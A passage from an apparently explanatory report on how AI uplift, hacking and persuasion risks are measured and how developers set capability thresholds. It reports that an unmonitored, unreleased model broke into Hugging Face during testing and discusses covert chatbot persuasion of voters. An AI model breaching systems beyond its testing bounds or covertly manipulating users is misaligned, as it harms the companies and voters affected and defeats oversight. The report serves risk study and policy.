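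*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considered only attackers who act alone and found a steeper relationship. It multiplies the number of people with the intent and resources by their chances of technical and operational success, and then by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. The report estimates that if AI let another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

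The novice trial suggests that the chatbots of mid-2025 gave far less help than that. The difference in completion rates, calculated from the trial's counts, was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7, and the tasks were easier than the full process. A new trial would be needed to show whether current systems would do better in the laboratory. Forecasters expected only slow progress, with 7% of the chatbot group succeeding in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

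These probabilities deserve less confidence than the laboratory results, because nobody can check them against a record of past epidemics of this kind. In the later survey, the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The probabilities are more useful for judging how much a given ability would change the risk than for stating the risk itself.

### From no successes to all of them

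In computer security, AI systems can attempt the whole chain without a human. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test from late 2026 in which three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the British institute's earlier networks, it had no weak route deliberately left for the models to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

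Scores on the smaller parts of a hacking job suggest that the models improved less suddenly than a jump from nothing to everything would imply. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol already had a 94% success rate on short challenges in attacking networks and 85% on finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both.

Both can be true because a pass/fail score on a long task greatly magnifies the final gains in per-step success. *The Last Ones*, an easier network that the institute used earlier in 2026, takes 32 steps. The table shows how the chance of completing a chain of that length changes as the chance of success per step improves, if the steps are independent and one failure ends the attempt.

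| Chance of success per step | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

Someone who counted steps would see steady progress down the middle column, while recording only passes and failures would show almost nothing in the first two rows and then a rapid rise. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones* in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten. Under the table's assumptions, the success rate per step only has to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to produce that doubling, although with ten attempts each, chance could also explain it.

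Pass/fail scores also can't distinguish between models that always pass. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect records on Zero Energy, but *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with the older model, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with the newer one.

Scoring probably doesn't explain the whole jump. The institute saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its networks before. If Zero Energy had a bottleneck that only original research could get past, GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of passing it may have been close to zero, however well it did elsewhere. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also shows that the comparison is a little unfair. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line of models,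 and the institute thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. Results for a model of in-between ability would show how steep the rise was, but nobody has published any.

### When is the jump in harm real?

A sudden rise in a score means a sudden rise in harm only if incomplete attempts do little damage. An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps and never reaches the files has usually stolen nothing. In that case, the last few points of reliability turn a harmless failure into a break-in, and the sudden rise in the score accurately reflects the harm. But if a company loses its customers' data at step ten, a test that records only complete success will miss that harm when the attempt fails later.

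Partial scores are better for anticipating a jump. If a model went from completing 4 steps to completing 15, evaluators would have plenty of warning before it could finish the chain reliably. In the novice trial, too, the count of completed workflows showed no benefit from chatbots, but the step-by-step record suggested that the chatbot group was getting further. Hong and colleagues think people who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible if those who didn't finish mainly ran out of time, but less so if everyone meets the same obstacle near the end.

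The break-ins on Zero Energy were complete, but the test differed from a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, although they had no passwords. Thesis9 points out that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, which gave the models less to search through but also fewer ways in.

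The missing defenders matter most because avoiding detection is the one skill in Irregular's report that hardly improved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on it and GPT-6 Astra 52%. An attack that had to get past an alert security team at five points, with a 52% chance at each, would succeed less than 4% of the time even if the model did everything else perfectly. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets.

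A low success rate is not very reassuring when attempts are cheap. At $168 a run, an attack that worked once in a hundred tries would cost about $17,000 per break-in, and the attacker could spread the tries over a hundred companies. But those would be separate chances only if the companies' defenses differed.

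## Can an experiment detect an effect that is small but large enough to matter?

Suppose a chatbot raises support for a candidate from 50% to 51%, and researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to use it and 1,000 not to. Even if the chatbot had no effect, the two groups would rarely show identical support, because chance decides who ends up in each. With groups of this size, the difference in support has a standard error of 2.2 points, meaning that chance alone typically produces a gap of about that size. The experiment could therefore easily miss a real effect of one point.

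By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If there were no effect, luck would produce a difference that large in only one study in twenty. Power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when the effect is real. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, explain that 80% power, a standard target in public health, requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the number of people needed in each group is then

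*n* ≈ ½ × (2.8 ÷ *d*)²

where *d* is the effect as a proportion. Detecting a one-point change (0.01) takes about 39,000 people per group, and detecting a 0.1-point change takes about 3.9 million. An effect a tenth as large needs a sample a hundred times as large.

Even an experiment with 80% power misses one real effect in five. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that this is too many when a miss could let through a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe, and recommends 95% power. Detecting a one-point change then requires a larger sample, 65,000 per group.

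### The smallest effect that matters

The smallest effect that matters is the smallest average effect whose implied risk would exceed what has been judged tolerable. For an election, it comes from running the earlier formula backwards:

smallest effect that matters = tolerated chance ÷ (reach × 2 × density at the threshold)

Suppose a regulator will tolerate an added 0.1% chance of changing the winner of an evenly matched race, the probability density near a tie is 0.1 per point of margin, and a tenth of voters use the chatbot. Because each switched vote changes the margin by two votes, the effect on those users must stay under 0.001 ÷ (0.1 × 2 × 0.1) = 0.05 points, or one switched vote per 2,000 users. Detecting an effect that small takes about 16 million people per group.

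| Tolerated chance | Density per point | Reach | Smallest effect that matters, in points | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.05 | 16 million |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 50% | 0.01 | 392 million |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.5 | 157,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5 | 157,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0056 | 10% | 0.9 | 49,000 |

The last row uses the historical density for a randomly chosen congressional race. We could therefore learn something useful about an ordinary race from a study of 100,000 people, but almost nothing about an evenly matched one.

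No outside research team could run the study in the first row. At the rate Velez and colleagues recruited people for their covert chatbot experiment, finding 31 million participants would take about 50 billion emails. Careful design can reduce the number of participants needed. With a final sample of 2,566, a simple comparison would have a standard error of about 2 points, but theirs was 1.36, presumably because they knew what participants had thought beforehand. Even with a design that precise, the study would need about 15 million people in total.

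A large platform could run an experiment big enough to detect such an effect. Anvari and colleagues cite a randomized trial of voting messages that covered 61 million Facebook users. But the company whose product is in question would then be running the test, and the test would itself be a persuasion campaign. An effect of 0.05 percentage points on 16 million voters would switch about 8,000 votes, nearly three times the number that would have reversed Mississippi's Senate race.

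Advertisers have had the same problem for decades. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analyzed 25 online field experiments with large US retailers and financial firms. A typical campaign cost 14 cents per person and had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Sales varied so much between customers, with a standard deviation of $75, that an experiment on 200,000 people would fail to detect this return 74% of the time. With two million people, it would fail only about 5% of the time. In the published version, Lewis and Rao (2015) report that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

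Replacing the experiment with a huge set of ordinary usage data doesn't solve this problem. In one of their examples, an ad pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the people who saw the ad were already one percentage point more likely to buy than those who didn't, that difference would be 60 times the effect the advertiser was looking for. Chatbot users differ from non-users by far more than one percentage point.

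Researchers can sometimes bound an effect by measuring its parts. Suppose auditors read the conversations of 3,000 randomly chosen users and find that the chatbot never argued for a candidate. They can then be 95% confident that it does so with fewer than one user in 1,000. Even if each such argument switched votes as effectively as the open conversation about basic income, by 21 points, the average effect would be at most about 0.02 points, below the limit of 0.05. The audit needs thousands of people instead of millions because it counts messages, which vary much less than votes do. However, it works only if the chatbot seldom argues for anyone and auditors can recognize persuasion. They could easily overlook a slant in the chatbot's selection of facts.

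Some researchers would give up on formal tests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes the trial run of a laboratory protocol, concludes that statistical power makes no sense as a goal for uplift studies. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes the way people work, partly because regulators don't currently need a single go or no-go answer. A description can show which step novices fail at, which a success rate can't. But it doesn't measure how much the risk has risen, and a developer whose own policy requires precautions above some capability threshold needs a yes-or-no answer.

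### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

With a standard error of 1.36 points, a study has only an 11% chance of detecting a true one-point effect, so its result would probably be nonsignificant whether or not the effect exists. Researchers often report such results as if they showed no effect. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, collected 279 claims of no effect from article abstracts in five top economics journals. More than 72% made the claim without qualification. Fitzgerald then reproduced the estimates behind 135 of the claims and tested whether they could rule out even a modest effect. Depending on the test, 36% to 63% could not.

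A better way to read a result is to compare its whole interval with the smallest effect that matters, assumed in the table to be one point.

| Estimate, in points | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | No | Too small to matter |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Yes | Too small to matter |
| 0.2 | −2.0 to 2.4 | No | Inconclusive |
| 3.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 | Yes | Large enough to matter |

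An estimate of 0.2 points is reassuring in the first row but uninformative in the third. For a safety question, the upper end of the interval matters most, because it is the largest effect that the data can't reasonably rule out. The covert chatbot's 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and its upper end is 74 times the 0.05-point limit. Likewise, the trial with 153 novices could not rule out that chatbots more than doubled the success rate.

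The formal version of this reading is an equivalence test. The researcher sets a margin on either side of zero, and the test succeeds if the confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the test uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests against effects above the upper margin, and the other against effects below the lower margin.

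An equivalence test keeps an imprecise result from being mistaken for evidence of safety, but it doesn't make the data more precise. Even if the chatbot had no effect, a study would need about 17 million people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect was within 0.05 percentage points of zero.

The test's usefulness also depends on its margin. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) warns that too wide a margin makes the conclusion meaningless, and that it is unclear how much bias comes from choosing the margin after seeing the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how harmful behavior arises inside language models, avoided any such bias by fixing its margin before the run. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested what language models can report about their own workings,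 reported the narrowest margin its data could support, so readers have to judge whether that was narrow enough.

General conventions are a poor basis for choosing margins for harms with a threshold. One of Fitzgerald's margins was 0.2 standard deviations, the usual benchmark for a "small" effect. Velez and colleagues could exclude a covert effect above 0.069 standard deviations on their three-question index, so by the 0.2 margin their chatbot would count as having practically no effect. But an effect of 0.069 standard deviations corresponds to roughly 4 points on a ballot, enough to decide many close races if the chatbot had wide reach.

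### Can earlier knowledge or more studies help?

A Bayesian analysis starts from a forecast of the effect, called a prior, and updates it with the new data. Suppose research on political campaigns leads an assessor to expect an effect close to zero, so the prior is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Combining this prior with an estimate of 1 point and a standard error of 1.36 gives a new best estimate of 0.12 points, with a 95% range from −0.8 to 1.0.

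The upper end has fallen from 3.7 points to 1.0, but the prior alone already put it at 1.0. The data raised the probability that the effect exceeds 0.05 points only slightly, from 46% to 56%. The Bayesian method does give a usable probability when a significance test gives only "inconclusive", and it shows how much of the answer came from the assumptions.

Those assumptions can be based on past trials. van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, used 23,747 results from medical trials to estimate how large true effects usually are compared with the noise, so that a new result can be adjusted to match. This works well for another trial of a familiar kind. It is riskier for a new AI system, because a prior based on older models would pull a surprising result toward what those models could do, making a real jump in ability look smaller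 than it was.

Pooling studies increases precision slowly. A hundred experiments as precise as the covert chatbot study would have a combined standard error of 0.14 points, still nearly three times the limit of 0.05. It would take about 5,800 such experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at that limit. Pooling also doesn't reduce errors that the studies share. If every experiment pays people to pay attention, or if journals publish only striking results, the average will be precise but still wrong. AI models also change so quickly that by the time there are enough studies to pool, many of them concern systems that few people still use.

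### Why small studies exaggerate

A study that is too small can also mislead when it finds a significant effect. With 1,000 people per group, a difference has to reach 4.4 points to be significant. If the true effect is one point, every significant estimate will be at least 4.4 times the size of the true effect, and some will have the wrong sign.

| People per group | Power to detect a true 1-point effect | Smallest significant estimate, in points | Average exaggeration when significant | Significant results with the wrong sign |
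|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7% | 4.4 | 5.3 times | 11% |
| 10,000 | 29% | 1.4 | 1.8 times | 0.1% |
| 39,000 | 80% | 0.7 | 1.1 times | Almost none |

Gelman and Carlin examine a study which reported that women's voting preferences in the 2012 US election differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle. Swings in presidential campaigns are small, so they thought a true difference of 2 points was at the upper end of what was plausible. If the true difference was 2 points, the study's standard error of 8.1 points gave it a power of only 6%. A significant estimate would then be, on average, 9.7 times the size of the true difference, and it would have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

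Power this low is common. In *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues examined more than 16,000 tests and found a median power of about 10%. Van Zwet's team estimated that the median for medical trials is 13% and that a barely significant result overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

The exaggeration then affects later research. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes how researchers use an inflated estimate to plan the next trial, which is then far too small and fails. In the example above, a planner who believed the average significant estimate of 5.3 points would recruit about 1,400 people per group and have an 8% chance of detecting the true effect. So if an early study reports a dramatic effect of AI persuasion or uplift and a replication is disappointing, both may have measured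 the same modest effect.

Statisticians disagree about the remedy. Gelman and Carlin want power calculations to use a realistic effect taken from outside research, because the smallest important effect may be much larger than any plausible effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect and correcting published estimates for bias. In elections, however, the smallest important effect is 0.05 points, which is smaller than many plausible effects. A study planned around a realistic one-point effect could detect it reliably, but could not show that a safer chatbot's effect was below 0.05 points. Researchers need the realistic figure to find out whether an effect exists, and the smallest important effect to show that a product is safe.

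### Do small effects add up?

Psychologists who defend small effects mostly argue that they accumulate. The argument began with *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (Abelson, 1985), which calculated how much of the variation in a single baseball at-bat is due to skill. Abelson also asked colleagues at Yale to guess the figure, and the median of 61 answers was 25%, about 75 times the calculated value. He concluded that tiny effects can matter, but only if they are reliably above zero and have substantial potential to accumulate.

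Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, extended the idea to everyday life. They imagined a student whose friendliness makes each of 20 daily social encounters go very slightly better (a correlation of 0.05). Within a month, the student would have about 550 encounters, as many as a baseball player's at-bats in a season, and the advantage in popularity would be as noticeable as batting skill. They made up the correlation for the illustration and acknowledged that some repeated effects level off or reverse. They also stressed reliable measurement, since it takes about 1,500 people to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero.

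Anvari and colleagues reply that anyone who relies on small effects accumulating has to show that they do. They cite an experiment in which groups of people stood looking up at an empty sky. More passers-by looked up as the group grew to five, but enlarging it further, up to fifteen, had little additional effect. They also describe US marriage programs based on research with middle-class couples. Among poorer couples, the programs had positive results at one site, no effect at six and negative results at one. Both examples show that multiplying a measured effect by the number of repetitions can give the wrong answer, though neither proves that persuasion fails to accumulate.

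For persuasion, the answer depends on how much of each effect lasts. Suppose a chatbot pushes its users by 0.02 points every month, which is below the 0.05-point limit. If two-fifths of the remaining effect survives each month, the total levels off at about 0.033 points. But persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In the experiment that compared AI with expert debaters, about 15% of the initial effect remained after a median of ten months. If that remainder were permanent, two years of monthly pushes would leave at least 0.07 points, which is over the limit.

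A short study can't distinguish between these cases, even with a very tight upper bound. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade other systems' work, warns that its own bounds don't limit what smaller effects could add up to over repeated rounds. To test for accumulation, researchers must vary the number of exposures and keep surveying people long after the last one.

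## How do AI companies and laws set capability thresholds now?

The leading developers' policies mostly describe capability thresholds in words rather than numbers, and the developers' own staff decide whether a given model fits the description. A developer that set a numerical limit on its chatbot's persuasiveness would struggle to prove that the chatbot had stayed under the limit, because most experiments can't detect the smallest effects that matter.

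Google's framework, now in version 3.1, has two kinds of capability threshold. At a critical capability level, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. At a tracked capability level, added in April 2026, the possible harm is "significant" but not severe. A model reaches the critical level for weapons if, in chosen scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". It reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", with severe expected harm as a result. Google has set tracked levels for weapons and for a model's ability to evade oversight, but none for manipulation, so a model whose manipulation could do significant but not severe harm reaches neither kind of threshold.

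OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It rates a model High if the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route. In biology, a model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to make a known threat, meaning help they would not otherwise have had.

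Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts who could design new ones
- being trusted with enough access to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely
- automating or dramatically speeding up research in key fields

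None of the four concerns persuasion or hacking.

The few numbers in these policies mostly concern AI research. Anthropic's research threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes completing a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A developer can observe the pace of its own research much more easily than it can count the attacks its model makes possible. Even so, Anthropic reworded its research threshold in both April and July 2026, and it acknowledges in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

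### From a test result to a precaution

Google tests each new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, so that a model doesn't pass a critical level unnoticed between tests. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff examine it more closely and prepare a response, usually safeguards. But if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold instead. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google can't release it publicly until an internal body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google also recommends stronger security against theft of the model.

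OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores, and can follow them with slower studies such as laboratory trials. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. A High rating requires safeguards before release. A Critical rating also requires them during development, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

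That rule faced its first serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing. Another unreleased model had already broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging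 Face* (2026).

OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule the danger out, before it had definite evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and it matches the advice to judge a safety study by the upper end of its interval. But someone still has to decide what counts as ruling a danger out. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

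Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do once a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic first promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

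### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Google DeepMind had not yet published a validated way to test for the manipulation level when it announced the level in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the research meant to supply one. Across nine studies, more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India made choices in areas such as finance (simulated investments) and health (dietary supplements).

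The researchers recorded each person's attitude, then randomly assigned people to material without AI, an AI model with a goal but no instruction to manipulate, or a model explicitly instructed to manipulate. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, gave people a chance to act on them, and explained what the study had been about. They also counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts. They could therefore measure both whether the AI changed minds and behavior (efficacy) and how often it tried to manipulate people (propensity).

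The models used manipulative tactics most when explicitly told to. They were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. An average across areas would be a poor guide to any one of them, so a reassuring result on supplements is weak evidence about investments or votes. King cautions that behavior in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside it.

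The study can show whether a model changes beliefs more than material without AI does, but King does not put a number on "substantially" or say how large an effect would have to be to reach the critical level. A shift in attitudes alone also cannot show the expected harm, which also depends on how many people are reached, how long the effect lasts and the distance to any harm threshold.

A model can also meet one part of Google's definition but not the other. A covert chatbot with a one-point effect and a tenth of voters as users has a 2.0% chance of changing the result of a level race. If the wrong result in a national election did $100 billion of harm, the expected harm would be $2 billion, which many people would call severe. But the chatbot would have changed the vote of only one user in a hundred, which is hard to call a substantial change in beliefs. The open argument about basic income,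 by contrast, moved opinion by 21 points, which is substantial by most standards, but its expected harm would be almost zero if hardly anyone chose to have the conversation. A model has to meet both parts, so a small but decisive effect could fall below the critical level however close the race.

Google's framework also leaves a gap around the most worrying election risk, which is a dominant provider slanting its own chatbot. The framework defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" using Google's models. Google does consider misuse by insiders, but judges that background checks and limits on access are enough for now. Anthropic advises the whole industry to adopt controls that would bind even a company's chief executive, but only once AI can automate research.

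### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk until April 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, quotes the old Critical threshold, which required content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. A chatbot that moved one user in a hundred would have fallen far below that threshold. So when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it gave up a standing commitment to measure it before release more than a safeguard against small effects.

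OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm and tests that measure it closely. The harm must be severe, meaning it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. It must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says that persuasion does not meet these criteria, though it does not go through them one by one, and that many of persuasion's dangers call for solutions across society. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead address persuasion through terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring how people use its models.

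Some of the criteria do count against tracking persuasion, since advertisers changed votes long before 2021 and a test before release can't show how many voters a model will reach. The last criterion is less of an obstacle than it looks, because although opinions shift slowly, an election result arrives all at once and is very hard to undo, as Romania's annulled vote showed. The definition of severe harm probably matters most, because it is based on deaths and financial losses, and an assessor may not be able to attribute many of either to a stolen election. Thezvi agreed that society has to respond to AI persuasion but didn't think this was a reason for OpenAI to stop tracking it.

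### What the law counts

Company policies like these became a basis for regulation, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act. Developers have begun to write separate documents to comply with these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restates California's test as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". On an ordinary reading, a material contribution doesn't have to be decisive, so a model could count even if an attack might have succeeded without it.

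The words "single incident" exclude far more. An attack that kills 60 people meets the threshold, but 6,000 deaths spread across 6,000 unrelated conversations do not. A changed election doesn't count either, because it involves no deaths or lost property. The rule makes sense for disasters, where investigators can examine one event and ask what the model did, but it misses harms that are rare per user and large in total.

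The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes how developers can comply with the AI Act, names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI's document describes this category as the strategic distortion of human behavior and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. Many small shifts in opinion could therefore qualify when taken together. But "strategic" implies a plan, so the category fits a covert campaign better than a chatbot that harms some of its users by accident.

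The table applies these definitions to two spread-out harms.

| Policy or law | What counts as severe | A covert chatbot campaign changes an election | A chatbot separately pushes thousands of users into crisis by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "Severe scale", with no figure | Only if the model changes beliefs substantially | Outside the misuse levels, since nobody is misusing the model |
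| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Not tracked since 2025 | Could be severe enough, but no tracked category covers it |
| Anthropic | Harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems | No threshold | No threshold |
| SB 53, as OpenAI restates it | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, from a single incident | No deaths or lost property to count | Each case is a separate incident |
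| EU Code, as OpenAI describes it | No figure for manipulation | Included | Probably left out |

Companies may still address harms that the policies in the table leave out. Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on social effects for risks short of catastrophe, and OpenAI studies its models' effects on emotional well-being. But neither company's policy in the table requires it to hold back a model because of those harms.

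Because of the EU Code, OpenAI's written commitments at least cover manipulation again. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, the company describes three tiers of rising capability. For manipulation it has no tiers, calls its approach exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. There is a good argument for this, since the harm depends heavily on how many people the model reaches, which can be seen only once people use it. But monitoring begins only after the model is available, and watching customers for manipulation doesn't check the company's own conduct.

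### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with some baseline, and the developers' baselines differ, sometimes within one document.

| Decision | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Google: has a model reached a misuse level? | A world without generative AI |
| Google: is the remaining risk low enough for release? | Partly, other public models and their safeguards |
| OpenAI: is a model High for biology? | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
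| OpenAI: is a model High for self-improvement? | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 |
| Anthropic: can a model replace experts on new weapons? | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic: does a model help make known weapons? | None stated |

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose ten models are released in succession, and each raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% relative to the model before it. Each increase looks modest compared with the previous model, but after the tenth release the chance is about 2.6 times what it was before the first. A fixed baseline captures this accumulation, but it also counts help that an attacker could already get elsewhere as part of the latest model's effect.

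Google's argument for a current baseline is that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. This is again the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. Two developers with equally dangerous models could both use this excuse, just as the two gunmen could.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit how they can use competitors' models to justify their own risks. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but only if it rigorously confirms this, judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, says publicly what it is doing, and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic must still report a model's absolute risk. If a marginal comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its chief executive, its board and the trust that oversees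 the company must all approve the report. These rules make the companies' reasoning visible, but they don't prevent risk from rising gradually through steps that are each small compared with those of other companies.

### Why the thresholds have so few numbers

Outside readers have complained most about vague wording. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, points out that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google doesn't explain how these differ in practice. The review welcomes tracked levels because they give earlier warning, but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but underspecified, because the new version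 generally doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

The results of the trial with 153 novices were compatible with chatbots raising the share who completed the core tasks by as much as seven percentage points. That rules out "meaningful" or "significant" help only if a seven-point increase is too small to qualify, and none of the three policies specifies how large an increase would have to be. Two careful assessors could therefore agree on every figure in the trial and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

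Developers have reasons for leaving the numbers out, and Anthropic's come from experience. Its first policy prescribed particular tests and a safety gap equal to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that gap and that its methods could not predict such gaps confidently, so it dropped the requirement. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, saying that fixed tests can miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. Google likewise says its assessments are partly subjective because the science is still developing.

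These are good reasons not to commit to one test, but weaker reasons for leaving open how much added risk is too much. That is a judgment about what society should tolerate, and a better test won't settle it. Naming a figure does have real drawbacks for a company, which may then have to hold back a profitable model because of a noisy estimate, or be held to a figure that later turns out to be badly chosen.

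A more basic criticism is that these policies use capability as a stand-in for risk. Google deems a model acceptable for release if it is below all the company's capability levels, because such a model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to serious harm. Google considers how widely it will release a model and how often people have attempted similar misuse only after the model has reached a level. It therefore treats a mildly persuasive model the same way regardless of how many people will use it or how close the next election is.

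Some thresholds already depend on more than a model's abilities. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could cross it in one job and not in another. One of Google's research levels depends on an outcome, applying when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development". Both thresholds concern activity largely inside AI companies, where the developer can see how people use the model. For persuasion and misuse, much of the relevant information is outside the company, in polls, bank accounts and the defenses of possible targets.

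## How should a capability threshold be set when harm comes in steps?

One way to use information from outside the company is to start with the harm and work backwards to the capability that would cause it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes three steps: decide how much risk is tolerable, model the ways an AI system could cause the harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit. Regulators of older technologies already state tolerable risk as a number. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

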